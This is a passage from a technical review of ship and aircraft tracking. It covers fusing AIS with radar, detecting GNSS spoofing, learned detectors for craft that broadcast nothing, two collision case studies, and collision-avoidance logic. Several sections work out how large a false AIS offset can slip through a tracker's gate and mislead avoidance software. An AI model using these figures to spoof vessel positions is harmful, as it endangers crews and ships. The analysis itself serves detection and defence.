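$$\frac{50^2}{50^2 + 10^2} = \frac{2500}{2600} \approx 96\%$$

and the combined estimate has a calculated error of 9.8 metres. This is why fusion is attractive when reports are honest: the error is a fifth of the radar's, and the ship also has a name.

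Suppose the other ship reports a position 131 metres from its true one. The difference between the AIS and radar positions should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2600} \approx 51$ metres, so a 99% gate accepts differences up to $2.58 \times 51 \approx 131$ metres. If we ignore random noise, the false report just passes. It moves the estimate by 96% of 131 metres, or about 126 metres, which is nearly 13 times the error of about 10 metres that the tracker still calculates.

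With noise, an offset at the edge of the gate passes only about half the time. A liar could instead choose an offset of 50 metres, which passes about 94% of the time and moves the estimate by 48 metres.

The next radar echo comes from the ship's true position, but the tracker now calculates that its estimate has only a small error, so the gain for a radar measurement is only about 4%. The echo pulls the estimate back by about 5 metres, and the next AIS report pushes it out again. An error of 126 metres matters little when ships pass a mile apart but much more in a narrow channel.

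A larger lie would fall outside the gate, and the tracker would then show two objects: a named one at the reported position and an unnamed one at the radar echo. This is confusing, but probably safer than a single high-confidence track in the wrong place, because the officer can see that the report and the radar don't match.

### Averaging and its limits

The gate tests one measurement at a time, which leaves most of the evidence unused. Averaging many measurements largely cancels random errors but leaves a constant offset. The average of 25 independent differences between AIS and radar has a standard deviation of $51/\sqrt{25} \approx 10$ metres, so an offset of 131 metres is about 13 standard deviations, which chance alone would practically never produce.

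The test has to compare AIS with radar alone, because the fused track has already moved most of the way to the false position and differs from it by only about 5 metres.

It also depends on the 25 errors being independent, and some errors affect every measurement alike. A radar whose bearing is half a degree out puts every echo at three nautical miles about 48 metres to one side. On a 300-metre ship, the echo may come from the bow while the reported position refers to an antenna near the stern. If the shared error has standard deviation $\sigma_b$ and the independent part has $\sigma_d$, the average of $n$ differences has standard deviation

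$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_d^2/n}$$

With $\sigma_b = 50$ metres and $n = 25$, this is 51 metres. The 131-metre offset is again 2.6 standard deviations, so 25 measurements are no more informative than one was before.

GNSS spoofing can create a different kind of shared error, in which a counterfeit signal shifts both ships' fixes by the same distance in the same direction. The distance between the ships according to AIS is still correct and matches radar, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the error. The ships can still avoid each other, but both are plotted in the wrong place on the chart and may run aground.

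A slow drift is harder to detect than a constant offset. *Role and Integration of Image Processing Systems in Maritime Target Tracking* (Zardoua, Sebbar and colleagues, 2022) gives the interval between radar updates as about 5 seconds, so 25 differences take about two minutes. An offset that starts at zero and grows by 20 metres a minute averages about 21 metres over that time, which is only two standard deviations. Each new report differs from the last by less than the normal AIS error, and the tracker treats the drift as motion at about 0.6 knots. Waiting longer makes the drift easier to detect if the radar's own shared errors stay constant in the meantime.

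### The price of protection

The simplest remedy is to assume that AIS is less accurate than it normally is. Using the same radar and the same 99% gate:

| Standard deviation assumed for AIS | Weight on AIS | Calculated error of the estimate | Largest offset that passes | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 96% | 10 m | 131 m | 126 m |
| 50 m | 50% | 35 m | 182 m | 91 m |
| 100 m | 20% | 45 m | 288 m | 58 m |

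If the tracker assumes a larger error in broadcast positions, a false broadcast shifts the estimate less, and the calculated error better reflects how wrong the estimate might be. But the gate also gets wider, so the tracker accepts false positions that are further from the truth. With an assumed error of 100 metres, the fused estimate is hardly better than radar alone, even for ships that report honestly. Gaglione and colleagues assumed 10 metres in their simulations but 100 metres in their sea test, although they don't present this as a defence.

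A better approach is to keep a radar-only track beside the fused one and compare it with the reports before combining them. The officer still gets the precise estimate when the sources agree, and a false report can't alter the radar track used to check it. However, this means maintaining more tracks, and radar-only tracks are more likely to switch from one ship to another in crowded water. Merging finished tracks also tends to be less accurate than combining raw measurements, which is why Gaglione and colleagues combined the raw measurements. Fusing raw measurements for the main estimate and keeping a separate radar-only track for checking would avoid most of that loss.

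Separate tracks also help identify the cause of an error. If one ship's report disagrees with its echo while all the others match, that ship is the likely source. If every report is offset from its echo by the same distance and direction, the fault is probably in the observer's own position.

### Checking one's own position

A ship can test its own GNSS fix without relying on any other vessel. Dagdilelis, Blanke and colleagues did this with radar and an electronic chart in *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022). Their program extracts the shoreline from a radar scan, then searches for the ship's position and heading that best align it with the charted shore, allowing for stray echoes. The radar position differed from GNSS with a standard deviation of 61 metres. Matching stationary echoes to charted buoys reduced this to 21 metres, but only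 where buoys had good radar reflectors. The alarm therefore uses only the shoreline, which is available whenever land is in radar range.

The alarm watches the distance $r$ between the GNSS position and the radar position. A fixed limit would work badly, because $r$ also changes with the shape of the coast and the age of the chart. In one voyage its spread narrowed during the first 20 minutes and then suddenly widened at around 35. Dagdilelis and colleagues instead compare two sliding windows of data, 9 and 18 minutes long, with a 10-minute gap. They fit a probability distribution to each and add up the evidence that the distributions differ:

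$$g = \sum_i \log \frac{p_1(r_i)}{p_0(r_i)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the distribution in the reference window and $p_1$ is the distribution in the test window. The alarm sounds when $g$ exceeds a threshold.

They tested this on data from a voyage in Denmark's South Funen Archipelago, adding a simulated sideways drift of 20 metres a minute to the GNSS position. In the case they highlight, a version that assumes a bell curve took 9 minutes to detect the drift, by which time the position was off by 180 metres. A version that estimates the distribution's shape from the data took 5.8 minutes, when the error was 116 metres. They recommend running both and raising the alarm when either responds.

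These times are encouraging for a coastal ship, but the false-alarm rate is much less certain. The team set the thresholds to give one false alarm a year, which at one sample every five seconds means one in about 6.4 million samples. An ordinary sea trial is too short to show whether the system achieves this. The team tuned the detectors on 1,000 simulated attacks spread across the voyage and reported their performance on the same attacks, so results on another coast could be worse.

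Because the windows keep moving, the test also adapts to a slow enough attack and misses it. If the drift were only 1 metre a minute, the windows would differ by about two dozen metres, well below the normal 61-metre spread, but the total error would pass 100 metres within two hours. A receiver that freezes because of jamming is much easier to detect, because at 10 knots its last position falls behind the ship by about 300 metres a minute.

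Away from land, a ship can use inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal. The ship adds up these measurements to estimate how far it has moved since its last good fix, so a sudden jump in the GNSS position is obvious. But small errors also add up, and an uncorrected acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 45 metres after five minutes and 180 metres after ten. Inertial checks are therefore less reliable at detecting a slow drift in the GNSS position than a sudden jump, unless the sensors are very good.

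In the essay *The navigation problem sensor fusion has to solve*, Dagdilelis argues for detecting an attack by its effect on the agreement between instruments, rather than looking for the attack on any one sensor. This also catches ordinary faults. He warns that bridge crews already suffer from information overload, which is a good reason to take the false-alarm rate seriously.

### What the fusion experiments tested

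Most published systems are designed to track ships accurately and attach the right name to each one. Researchers often test these systems with missing AIS reports, but seldom with believable false ones.

Gaglione and colleagues tested their tracker on 7.5 hours of data from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, and two long-range coastal radars near La Spezia and Pisa. The tracker still followed ships that sent no AIS reports, but couldn't name them. The main comparison was with a version that processes each AIS report as it arrives. Grouping the reports received between radar scans cut the average number of identity errors from 0.78 to 0.05 and raised the share of time on target from 82% to 99%, but slightly increased the number of false tracks.

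However, the team had no other record of where the ships were, so they used AIS as the truth. A tracker that followed a false report would therefore score well, and a correct track of a ship that wasn't broadcasting would count as false. They say the sea data don't support definite conclusions. *Space-based Global Maritime Surveillance. Part II* (2020) has a similar limitation. It combines satellite radar with AIS off Malta, and compares the estimated track of the vehicle carrier *Gaia Leader* with a "real" track derived from AIS.

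*NavEYE* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a better reference, a separate GPS logger on a ferry near Zhoushan in China. A ship in the same area collected 135 minutes of AIS, radar and camera data. Measured against the logger, the typical position error (root mean square) was 215 metres for radar, 87 metres for AIS and 70 metres for the two combined. The error with an extended Kalman filter was 76 metres. The AIS error is far above the 10 metres in the worked example, perhaps because messages are already out of date when the tracker uses them.

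Matching AIS reports with radar was a bigger weakness than position accuracy. Even with nobody trying to deceive the system, only about 83% of the AIS–radar pairs it made were correct, and it found about 80% of the true pairs. When it matched on position alone, only 63% of its pairs were correct. Adding speed and course raised that to 83%.

The camera adds a check that doesn't depend on AIS. After a neural network finds the ships in the picture, NavEYE matches each one to a track by bearing and approximate distance. These matches were right 97% of the time in open water, 75% in narrow channels and 80% in ports. Matching by bearing alone was right only 32% of the time overall, because ships often line up behind one another. Cameras also have a much shorter range than AIS. Zardoua and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 kilometres for automatic video surveillance.

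Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of AIS broadcasts. Switching straight to radar made the track jump by 210 metres and left it an average of 144 metres off. NavEYE extends the old fused track and gradually shifts weight to radar, which cut the jump to 23 metres and the average error to 38 metres. If the published decay constant is per second, the old track has less than 1% of the weight after ten seconds, so the method smooths the switch to radar but does little to help during a long AIS outage.

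The NavEYE fusion experiments contain no deliberately false reports, but the published settings suggest that the system would be vulnerable to them. Its gate accepts reports within three standard deviations, and the standard deviation for latitude is 0.005 degrees, or about 560 metres. A report could therefore be around 1.6 kilometres too far north and still pass if everything else agreed. The printed constants also give AIS more than 99.9% of the weight at every distance, so nearly all of that error would reach the estimate. These constants may contain a mistake, since they conflict with the paper's statement that radar counts for more at short range and don't explain how fusion could be so much more accurate than AIS alone.

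*Asynchronous Trajectory Matching-Based Multimodal Maritime Data Fusion for Vessel Traffic Surveillance* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines AIS with fixed cameras on inland waterways. The system deletes records with missing or abnormal values and fills gaps between messages by assuming each vessel kept its last reported speed and course. When one vessel hides another from the camera, the system uses AIS to predict where the hidden one should be in the picture. This is a sensible way to handle late messages, but a believable false position would probably survive the cleaning and affect the result most when the camera couldn't see the vessel.

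*SpoofTrackBench* (2025), a benchmark for tracking drones, comes closer to the missing test. It feeds spoofed data to radar trackers and treats disagreement between radar and ADS-B as grounds for a warning. An equivalent for ships would need an independent record of each vessel's position, plus false reports with offsets small enough to pass the gate.

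## Can learned detectors find ships and aircraft that broadcast nothing?

When another ship sends no AIS reports, a tracker has to rely on its own ship's sensors. Radar may miss small boats, and many drones can't carry or power a radar. Engineers have therefore trained neural networks to find craft in pictures from cameras, thermal imagers and radar satellites.

A craft looks the same whether or not its transmitter is on, so in principle a detector should find silent craft as easily as broadcasting ones. The best detectors find large, nearby ships well but are much worse at finding small and distant ones. Their accuracy on silent craft is less certain, because researchers often use AIS broadcasts to label the ships in their training and test images.

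### From a picture to a bearing and a range

*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera system that detects other aircraft from a drone or light plane. The system takes two successive frames and shifts one to cancel the camera's motion, then a neural network calculates five maps of the scene. The first map scores each point on whether an aircraft is centred there. The other four give the size of a box around the aircraft, a fine correction to its centre, its movement since the last frame and the logarithm of its distance. The software finds the peaks in the first map and reads the other values at the same points. A second network then processes a small crop around each peak and rejects clouds, birds and other false alarms.

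An object's horizontal position in the picture gives its bearing. *Image and AIS Data Fusion Technique for Maritime Computer Vision Applications* (Gülsoylu, Koch and colleagues, 2023) used webcams on the Elbe in Hamburg and found that the relation is close to linear when the camera is level. If a camera covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels, each degree takes up 32 pixels, so a ship 480 pixels right of centre is 15 degrees to the right of where the camera points.

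Range is harder to estimate. On flat water, an object at distance $d$ from a camera at height $h$ appears about $h/d$ radians below the horizontal. With the same camera 10 metres above the sea, a ship 4 kilometres away appears 4.6 pixels below the horizontal. An error of up to one pixel in either direction gives an estimated distance between 3.3 and 5.1 kilometres, and the image shifts by 32 pixels if the camera pitches by one degree.

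Another option is to train the network to estimate distance directly, as AirTrack does. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (2025) describes a contest that used buoys for this, because the true distance can be calculated from the ship's GNSS position and the buoy's position on the chart. A network trained this way may only learn how large a buoy looks at each distance, which would be little help with ships.

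A camera can also estimate the time to closest approach (TCPA) without knowing the range, from how fast the object grows in the picture. If the box has area $a_1$ in one frame and $a_2$ after a time $\Delta t$, Ghosh and colleagues use

$$\text{TCPA} = \frac{\Delta t}{\sqrt{a_2/a_1} - 1}$$

If an object's bounding box grows in area by 21% in one second, the estimated time to collision is 10 seconds. But if a distant aircraft's box is 15 pixels wide, growth of one pixel a second gives an estimate of 15 seconds and growth of two gives 7.5, so an error of one pixel a second can halve the estimate.

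In a satellite radar image, every pixel corresponds to a known place on the sea, so a detection gives a position directly.

### Small ships, haze and darkness

Distance leaves a detector with fewer pixels and less contrast. A 10-metre boat seen side-on from 5 kilometres is less than 4 pixels wide in the camera above. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, give the usual model of haze:

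$$g = f\,t + A(1 - t)$$

Here $f$ is the brightness in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the haze and $t$ is the fraction of light that gets through. Haze multiplies the difference in brightness between a boat and the water behind it by $t$. If 80% of the light gets through each kilometre, 33% of that difference is left at 5 kilometres.

*WUTDet* (Liang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 detectors on pictures taken from a 35-metre supply vessel over three months in the waters around Zhoushan, China. People drew boxes around 381,378 ships in about 100,000 images. The scores below are average precision, which rewards a detector for finding more ships, raising fewer false alarms and drawing its boxes accurately, so a score of 57% doesn't mean the detector finds 57% of ships.

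| Detector | Small (under 32×32 pixels) | Medium | Large (over 96×96 pixels) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEIM-D-FINE-S, the best overall | 56.7% | 73.1% | 88.4% | 31 |
| YOLOX-S | 50.0% | 69.5% | 86.0% | 61 |
| YOLOv8-S | 33.5% | 69.1% | 87.2% | 60 |
| VMamba-T, 640×640 input | 3.7% | 56.1% | 81.1% | 8 |
| VMamba-T, 1333×800 input | 34.5% | 66.0% | 82.1% | 3 |

These detectors are all fairly good on large ships and differ mostly on small ones, which make up 35% of the labels. Higher resolution helps a lot but takes more computing time. All these scores may be somewhat too high, because the images are frames taken every 1 to 5 seconds from video. The paper mentions no rule for keeping frames from one video in the same set, so nearly identical images may be in both the training and test sets.

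The best detector scored lower in rain (65.5%) and glare (70.7%) than in normal conditions (71.9%), but oddly it scored higher in fog and low light (72.9% in both). Every model did better in fog, although Liang and colleagues write that fog made every model worse. This is likely because annotators could only label the ships they could see. A ship hidden by fog has no label, so missing it doesn't lower the detector's score. Foggy images averaged 2.9 labelled ships and normal ones 4.0, which fits this explanation, although the foggy scenes may simply have had fewer ships.

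Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they work in the dark. In *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026) describe a contest on thermal images in which 63.4% of the objects were smaller than 32×32 pixels. The winning team combined six networks and scored 49%, against 31% for the organisers' baseline. But its system took roughly 100 seconds per image, while the baseline handled about 32 images a second. Two ships closing at 30 knots would get 1.5 kilometres nearer to each other in 100 seconds.

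Neither benchmark gives results by distance. *MMUSV-Sim* (2026) does, but only for simulated lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and only out to 200 metres. At 150–200 metres, a single unmanned vessel scored about 51%, and vessels that pooled their sensor data scored 80%. Ships over 100 metres long were the hardest group, because a sensor that sees only part of a hull can't easily locate the rest. At a closing speed of 30 knots, a ship detected at 200 metres is 13 seconds away.

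### Aircraft without transponders

Ghosh and colleagues trained and tested AirTrack on 164 hours of flight video released by Amazon. It tracked at least 95% of aircraft out to 700 metres. It detected only 46% of labelled aircraft in individual frames across all distances, since many were more than a kilometre away. The figure was 59% for aircraft seen against the sky and 36% for those seen against the ground.

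Suppose a drone flying at 60 knots meets a light aircraft head-on at 120 knots. They close at 180 knots, or 92.6 metres a second, so 700 metres gives

$$\frac{700}{92.6} \approx 7.6 \text{ seconds}$$

If tracking begins at 700 metres and the drone waits for three seconds of steady tracking before it reacts, it has under five seconds left to turn.

AirTrack raised 0.0018 false alarms per image. At ten images a second, that is about 65 an hour for each of the hardware's six cameras. The number of separate alarms would be lower, because the same cloud can cause false alarms in several images in a row. Without the second network, the rate would be about six times higher.

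Other tests report longer ranges, but the numbers mean something different:

| Test | Range | What the range means | False alarms | Warning at 180 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | 700 m | At least 95% tracked within it | 0.0018 per image | 7.6 s |
| James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *A Novel Technique for Rejecting Non-Aircraft Artefacts*, aircraft above the horizon | 2,445 m | Average detection range | None | 26 s |
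| *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* (2019) | 1,560 m | Average detection range | None | 17 s |
| *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) | 1,635 m | Average detection range | None | 18 s |

We can learn little from an average detection range about the worst encounters, which matter most for safety. The zero false-alarm counts also come from a threshold tuned on the test recordings, so the same threshold could well produce false alarms on another day. *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid* requires an aircraft to appear in 31 consecutive frames, the smallest number that gave no false alarms on those recordings. With 16 frames, the system detected aircraft further away but raised 48 false alarms an hour.

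Ghosh and colleagues say AirTrack meets an industry standard for detecting and avoiding aircraft. This holds for two of the five combinations of drone speed and turn rate they list. One of those two requires 703 metres, which they round to 700.

### When broadcasts supply the labels

A detector learns from images with labelled objects. Generating the labels automatically from AIS is faster than marking objects by hand, but it leaves silent ships unlabelled. Training penalises the network for a high score wherever there is no label, so the network learns to treat silent ships as background.

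The damage will not show up in a test labelled the same way. Suppose an area contains 60 broadcasting ships and 40 silent ones, and a detector finds 54 of the first group and 20 of the second, with no false alarms. It has found 74% of the ships. But a test that uses AIS as the truth counts only the 60 broadcasting ships, so the detector's measured detection rate is 90%. The test also counts the 20 silent ships as false alarms, which gives a precision of 73%. A second detector that finds the same 54 broadcasting ships and no silent ones would have the same measured detection rate and a precision of 100%, so it would score higher despite finding 20 fewer ships.

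The loss in practice depends on how much silent ships differ from broadcasting ones. A network trained on labelled cargo ships will probably recognise a cargo ship that has switched off its transmitter. It may not recognise a small fishing boat if few such boats carry AIS. The satellite-radar census found that most industrial fishing vessels were untracked, so AIS labels alone would leave them out.

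Some maritime datasets use AIS in safer ways than others. For *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), researchers marked the ships in satellite radar images first and used AIS only to add their types. AIS matched 2,014 of the 3,783 ships. The other 1,769 stayed in the dataset as "Unknown", whereas labels from AIS alone would have left them out. Many of them may have been broadcasting, because the AIS data had gaps in coverage.

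*Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) describes a system that discards ships it can't match to AIS data. In a sample of 500 images with 581 ships, about a quarter of the ships got no annotation, partly because AIS messages or headings were missing. Another nine apparently got a neighbour's data because their own was missing. In *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025), people drew the boxes around vessels, but the software used AIS tracks to choose which satellite images to download, so silent vessels could enter the dataset only if they were near a broadcasting one.

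The same weakness affects work aimed at silent ships. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) presents a method for identifying these ships, but the labels in one of its test sets come from AIS messages matched to bright spots in the image.

### What human labelling added to xView3

In *xView3-SAR*, Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with human labels. Their dataset has 991 satellite radar images and 243,018 labels for ships and fixed structures such as wind turbines. An automatic system detected bright objects and matched them to AIS, and trained annotators separately marked objects in 437 of the images. In the final test set, 53% of the labels came from both sources, 45% from people alone and under 2% from the automatic system alone. The annotators therefore added about 80% more labels to those from the automatic system.

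Not all of the labels that came only from people mark silent ships. Some mark fixed structures, and some mark ships close to shore that the automatic system tends to miss. The annotators could also be wrong, since a rock and a small ship look alike at a resolution of 20 metres. The contest that used the dataset therefore excluded low-confidence labels from scoring.

Human labels improved the tests more than the training, because the 554 training images have only automatic labels, although contestants also got 50 validation images with human labels. Paolo and colleagues don't make clear how many silent ships the automatic labels include. The automatic system starts from radar detections, which don't require AIS, but they list the source of every training label as "AIS" and warn that automatic labelling alone would miss vessels that don't broadcast.

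The winning detector's F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that were correct, was 0.77. Within two kilometres of shore, the score fell to 0.53. Performance improved with ship size, and small vessels were harder to find in the Adriatic than elsewhere, perhaps because more of them are non-metallic.

### Accuracy on silent craft alone

Paolo and colleagues argue that their dataset lets a model detect vessels whether or not they broadcast. That is plausible, but they break down the winner's results by region and ship length, not by whether the ship was broadcasting. There appears to be no published comparison of accuracy on broadcasting and silent ships or aircraft.

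The closest evidence on ships that broadcast nothing is in *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data*, where detectors did better on ships that should have had AIS than on all ships. But the set of all ships included moored and partly hidden ones, which are harder to detect, so the difference may have nothing to do with broadcasting.

The labels are less suspect for aircraft. Ghosh and colleagues labelled their own flight tests by hand, so an aircraft would count even if its transponder was off. But they tested only ordinary light aircraft and a helicopter, so their results are little evidence of how well a detector would find balloons or small drones, which also fly without transponders.

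The released xView3 images should allow a rough comparison for ships. Researchers could measure what share of the ships with AIS matches a detector finds, then do the same for ships that only people marked, comparing ships of similar length in open water with good AIS coverage.

Another approach is to hide the AIS data of ships that do broadcast. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) withheld the tracks of 204 of 1,022 vessels in a test of matching satellite detections of ships' radio signals to AIS tracks. This left 3,330 detections with no correct match. A simple check of time and distance rejected 70% of these, because no other vessel's track was close enough. Hiding tracks is an easy way to test whether a system detects that a report is missing. But the hidden ships normally broadcast, so the test doesn't measure how well a detector finds the small boats that never carried a transmitter.

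## How do ships avoid a vessel that is silent or misreported?

Finding a silent ship on radar prevents a collision only if someone works out where the ship is heading and turns in time. In November 2018, two ships collided even though both crews and a traffic centre had radar that could have warned them. Another collision, in June 2025, happened in an area where many reported positions were false, although these may have had little to do with it.

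### *Helge Ingstad* and *Sola TS*

The Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* was sailing south through the Hjeltefjord, near Bergen, at about 17 knots. Its AIS set was receiving but not transmitting. The tanker *Sola TS*, loaded with crude oil, had just left a terminal and was heading north. It was a clear night with a calm sea. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part one report on the collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) reconstructs the last four minutes:

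| Time | Distance apart | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:57:25 | 2,720 m | The tanker's pilot asks for the approaching ship's AIS data, and the master finds none |
| 03:59:02 | 1,510 m | The pilot asks the master to flash a signal lamp at the frigate |
| 03:59:56 | 875 m | The pilot calls the frigate by name, after the traffic centre suggests who it might be |
| 04:00:27 | 500 m | The frigate's officer says he or she will turn to starboard after passing "the platform" |
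| 04:01:15 | 0 m | The ships collide |

The pilot needed 151 of the last 230 seconds to find out whom to call. If the frigate had been broadcasting, its name would have been available on the tanker's bridge from the start.

But the frigate's silence doesn't explain why its own crew failed to avoid the tanker, which was broadcasting. Two officers were handing over the watch when they noticed a brightly lit object near the terminal. It had an AIS signal but no speed vector, and one of them read the name *Sola TS*. They assumed it was stationary, perhaps a quay or a fish farm. The tanker's deck lights made its navigation lights hard to see, which made the mistake harder to notice. When the pilot told the frigate to turn to starboard, the officer on watch refused because the turn would bring the frigate too close to the object.

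The frigate's navigation system raised collision alarms only for ships that the crew had selected for tracking. Neither crew was tracking the other ship on radar. The frigate's crew had phoned the traffic centre before entering its area, but the operator forgot to plot the frigate. When he did, 141 seconds before the impact, his screen showed the ships on a collision course.

The Norwegian Navy's rules required crews to be extra vigilant when they weren't transmitting AIS. Since 2014, however, its ships had generally sailed without transmitting, and the Navy had no procedures to compensate. The Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended such procedures, along with wider use of an encrypted AIS mode. That mode would very probably have identified the frigate to the traffic centre, but not to the tanker.

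### *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*

The tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz just after midnight on 17 June 2025, and both caught fire. Iran and Israel had begun exchanging missiles the week before, and GNSS interference in the area had increased sharply.

Most accounts of the collision blame the crews. In Lloyd's List's *Tankers collide in Strait of Hormuz*, Richard Smale, a ship-tracking manager and former deck officer, describes *Front Eagle* coming up on the slower *Adalynn* at about 12 knots. In his account, *Adalynn* then turned to port, possibly without *Front Eagle*'s crew noticing, and *Front Eagle* turned to starboard into *Adalynn*'s path. Invezz's *Navigational error blamed for two oil tanker crash near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the tracking service TankerTrackers.com also doubted that electronic warfare was responsible. In a preliminary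 statement carried by MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025), the UAE's energy ministry said the likely cause was a misjudgement by one of the ships.

Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* takes the opposite view, that interference "unquestionably played a role", but concedes that nobody has determined how large. It suggests that an autopilot following a GPS route could have made a wrong turn, or that bad position data could have added to the crew's workload. In a talk reported by Yachting Monthly, Ramsey Faragher, director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, attributed one collision in 2025 to GNSS interference, but he didn't name the ships.

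The accounts also disagree about timing. Lloyd's List dates the interference with *Front Eagle*'s AIS to 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision. Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes sustained interference earlier on the day of the collision. Windward's post contains careless errors, such as giving the cargo as nearly 2 million tonnes on a ship that can carry about 300,000.

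Navigational error seems the better-supported explanation. The two turns are described from AIS tracks, and those tracks would make little sense if interference had been moving the ships' positions by miles at the time. This doesn't exclude a smaller position error or a distracted crew. The ships' voyage recorders could settle much of the dispute, but no official investigation report appears to be public.

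### What the collision regulations require

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) date from 1972 and don't mention AIS. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. AIS counts as one of those means, so a crew should use it, but it doesn't replace the others.

Rule 7 requires crews to make proper use of radar, which includes scanning at long range and plotting what they detect. It forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". If crews are unsure whether there is a risk of collision, they must act as though there is. The belief that *Sola TS* was stationary because it had no speed vector looks like the kind of assumption this rule forbids.

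The same rule includes a test that needs only a compass. If the bearing of an approaching ship doesn't change appreciably, the two ships are at risk of colliding.

Other rules prescribe the manoeuvre. When two power-driven ships meet head-on, Rule 14 requires both to turn to starboard. When they cross, Rule 15 requires the ship that has the other on its starboard side to give way. Rule 13 requires an overtaking ship to keep clear. These duties depend on where the other ship is and which way it is heading, so a false report can leave two crews with different ideas of who should turn. When fog prevents ships from seeing each other, Rule 19 applies instead. A crew that detects another ship by radar alone must judge the risk and act in ample time.

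### CPA and TCPA

Ships measure the risk of collision by the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the smallest distance the two ships will reach on their present courses, and the time until then (TCPA). Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the other ship's position relative to one's own and $\mathbf{v}$ its relative velocity. Then

$$\text{TCPA} = -\frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{|\mathbf{v}|^2}, \qquad \text{CPA} = \left|\mathbf{r} + \mathbf{v}\,\text{TCPA}\right|$$

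A negative TCPA means that the ships have already passed their closest point.

Suppose one ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another is 4 nautical miles ahead and 0.1 miles to the right, heading south at 10 knots. In miles and knots, $\mathbf{r} = (0.1, 4)$ and $\mathbf{v} = (0, -20)$, which gives

$$\text{TCPA} = \frac{4 \times 20}{20^2} = 0.2 \text{ hours} = 12 \text{ minutes}, \qquad \text{CPA} = 0.1 \text{ miles}$$

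An alarm set to 0.5 miles should sound. But if the other ship's reports place it 0.9 miles too far to the right, then $\mathbf{r} = (1.0, 4)$. The TCPA is still 12 minutes, but the CPA becomes 1.0 mile, so the alarm does not sound.

Radar shows the error mainly in the bearing:

| Time to closest approach | Distance ahead | True bearing off the bow | Reported bearing off the bow |
|---|---|---|---|
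| 12 min | 4 miles | 1.4° | 14.0° |
| 9 min | 3 miles | 1.9° | 18.4° |
| 6 min | 2 miles | 2.9° | 26.6° |
| 3 min | 1 mile | 5.7° | 45.0° |

According to the reports, the ship's bearing is moving quickly away from the bow and the ship will pass clear, but its radar echo stays almost dead ahead. A lookout could also notice this by taking two bearings by eye.

Radar can calculate the CPA without a report from the other ship, though less precisely. Suppose the tracker uses just two radar positions, taken 4 miles and 3 miles away, each with a sideways error of 50 metres. Extending the line through them to the closest point multiplies the error by five, to 250 metres or 0.13 miles. A CPA estimated at 0.1 miles would still be well under the alarm limit with that error added. Using all the echoes received in those three minutes would make the estimate more precise.

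The alarm is reliable only if the position it uses is accurate. A working radar may not help if the crew has not selected the echo for tracking, or if the alarm uses a track that combines radar and AIS but gives AIS nearly all the weight. A well-designed tracker with a 50-metre radar error would not merge radar and AIS positions that are 0.9 miles apart.

### How avoidance software uses the other ship's state

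A rule-based system uses the other ship's bearing, course and speed to classify the encounter as head-on, crossing or overtaking, then applies the corresponding rule. In the example, the other ship will pass a mile away according to the false report, so the system does nothing.

An optimising planner compares many possible tracks. It predicts where the other ship will go and gives each track a cost, which might be

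$$J = \text{extra distance} + w_1 \times \text{collision risk} + w_2 \times \text{rule violations}$$

where the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ determine how much detour the planner accepts for safety and for compliance with the rules. It then chooses the track with the lowest cost.

The false report doesn't just hide the danger from this planner. It also makes the right manoeuvre look dangerous. If the ship turns $\theta$ degrees to starboard while the other holds its course, and both keep the same speed, the new CPA is

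$$\text{CPA} = \left|R\sin\frac{\theta}{2} - a\cos\frac{\theta}{2}\right|$$

where $R$ is the distance ahead and $a$ is the distance to the right, and the turn is treated as instant. With $R = 4$ and a turn of 32 degrees:

| Action | CPA from the false report ($a = 1.0$) | True CPA ($a = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 1.0 mile | 0.1 miles |
| Turn 32° to starboard | 0.14 miles | 1.0 mile |

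The planner would therefore reject the starboard turn that Rule 14 requires. The officer on *Helge Ingstad* made much the same mistake without any false report, by refusing to turn towards a misidentified object.

Engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a program in simulation, rewarding it for making progress, keeping clear of other ships and obeying the rules. The resulting policy turns observed positions and speeds directly into steering commands. It doesn't need to explicitly forecast the other ship's path, so if it reacts badly to a false report, there may be no wrong forecast for an engineer to find.

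All three approaches treat the water around a silent ship as empty unless the ship's own sensors detect it.

### Steering a ship with ghosts

*Collision-avoidance capabilities reduction after a cyber-attack to the navigation sensors*, by Longo, Martelli and colleagues, used Genoa simulations to measure how far a ghost could lead an autonomous ship off its route. The attacker already had access to the ship's internal navigation network and could insert false AIS messages there to make the ship pass through a point the attacker chose.

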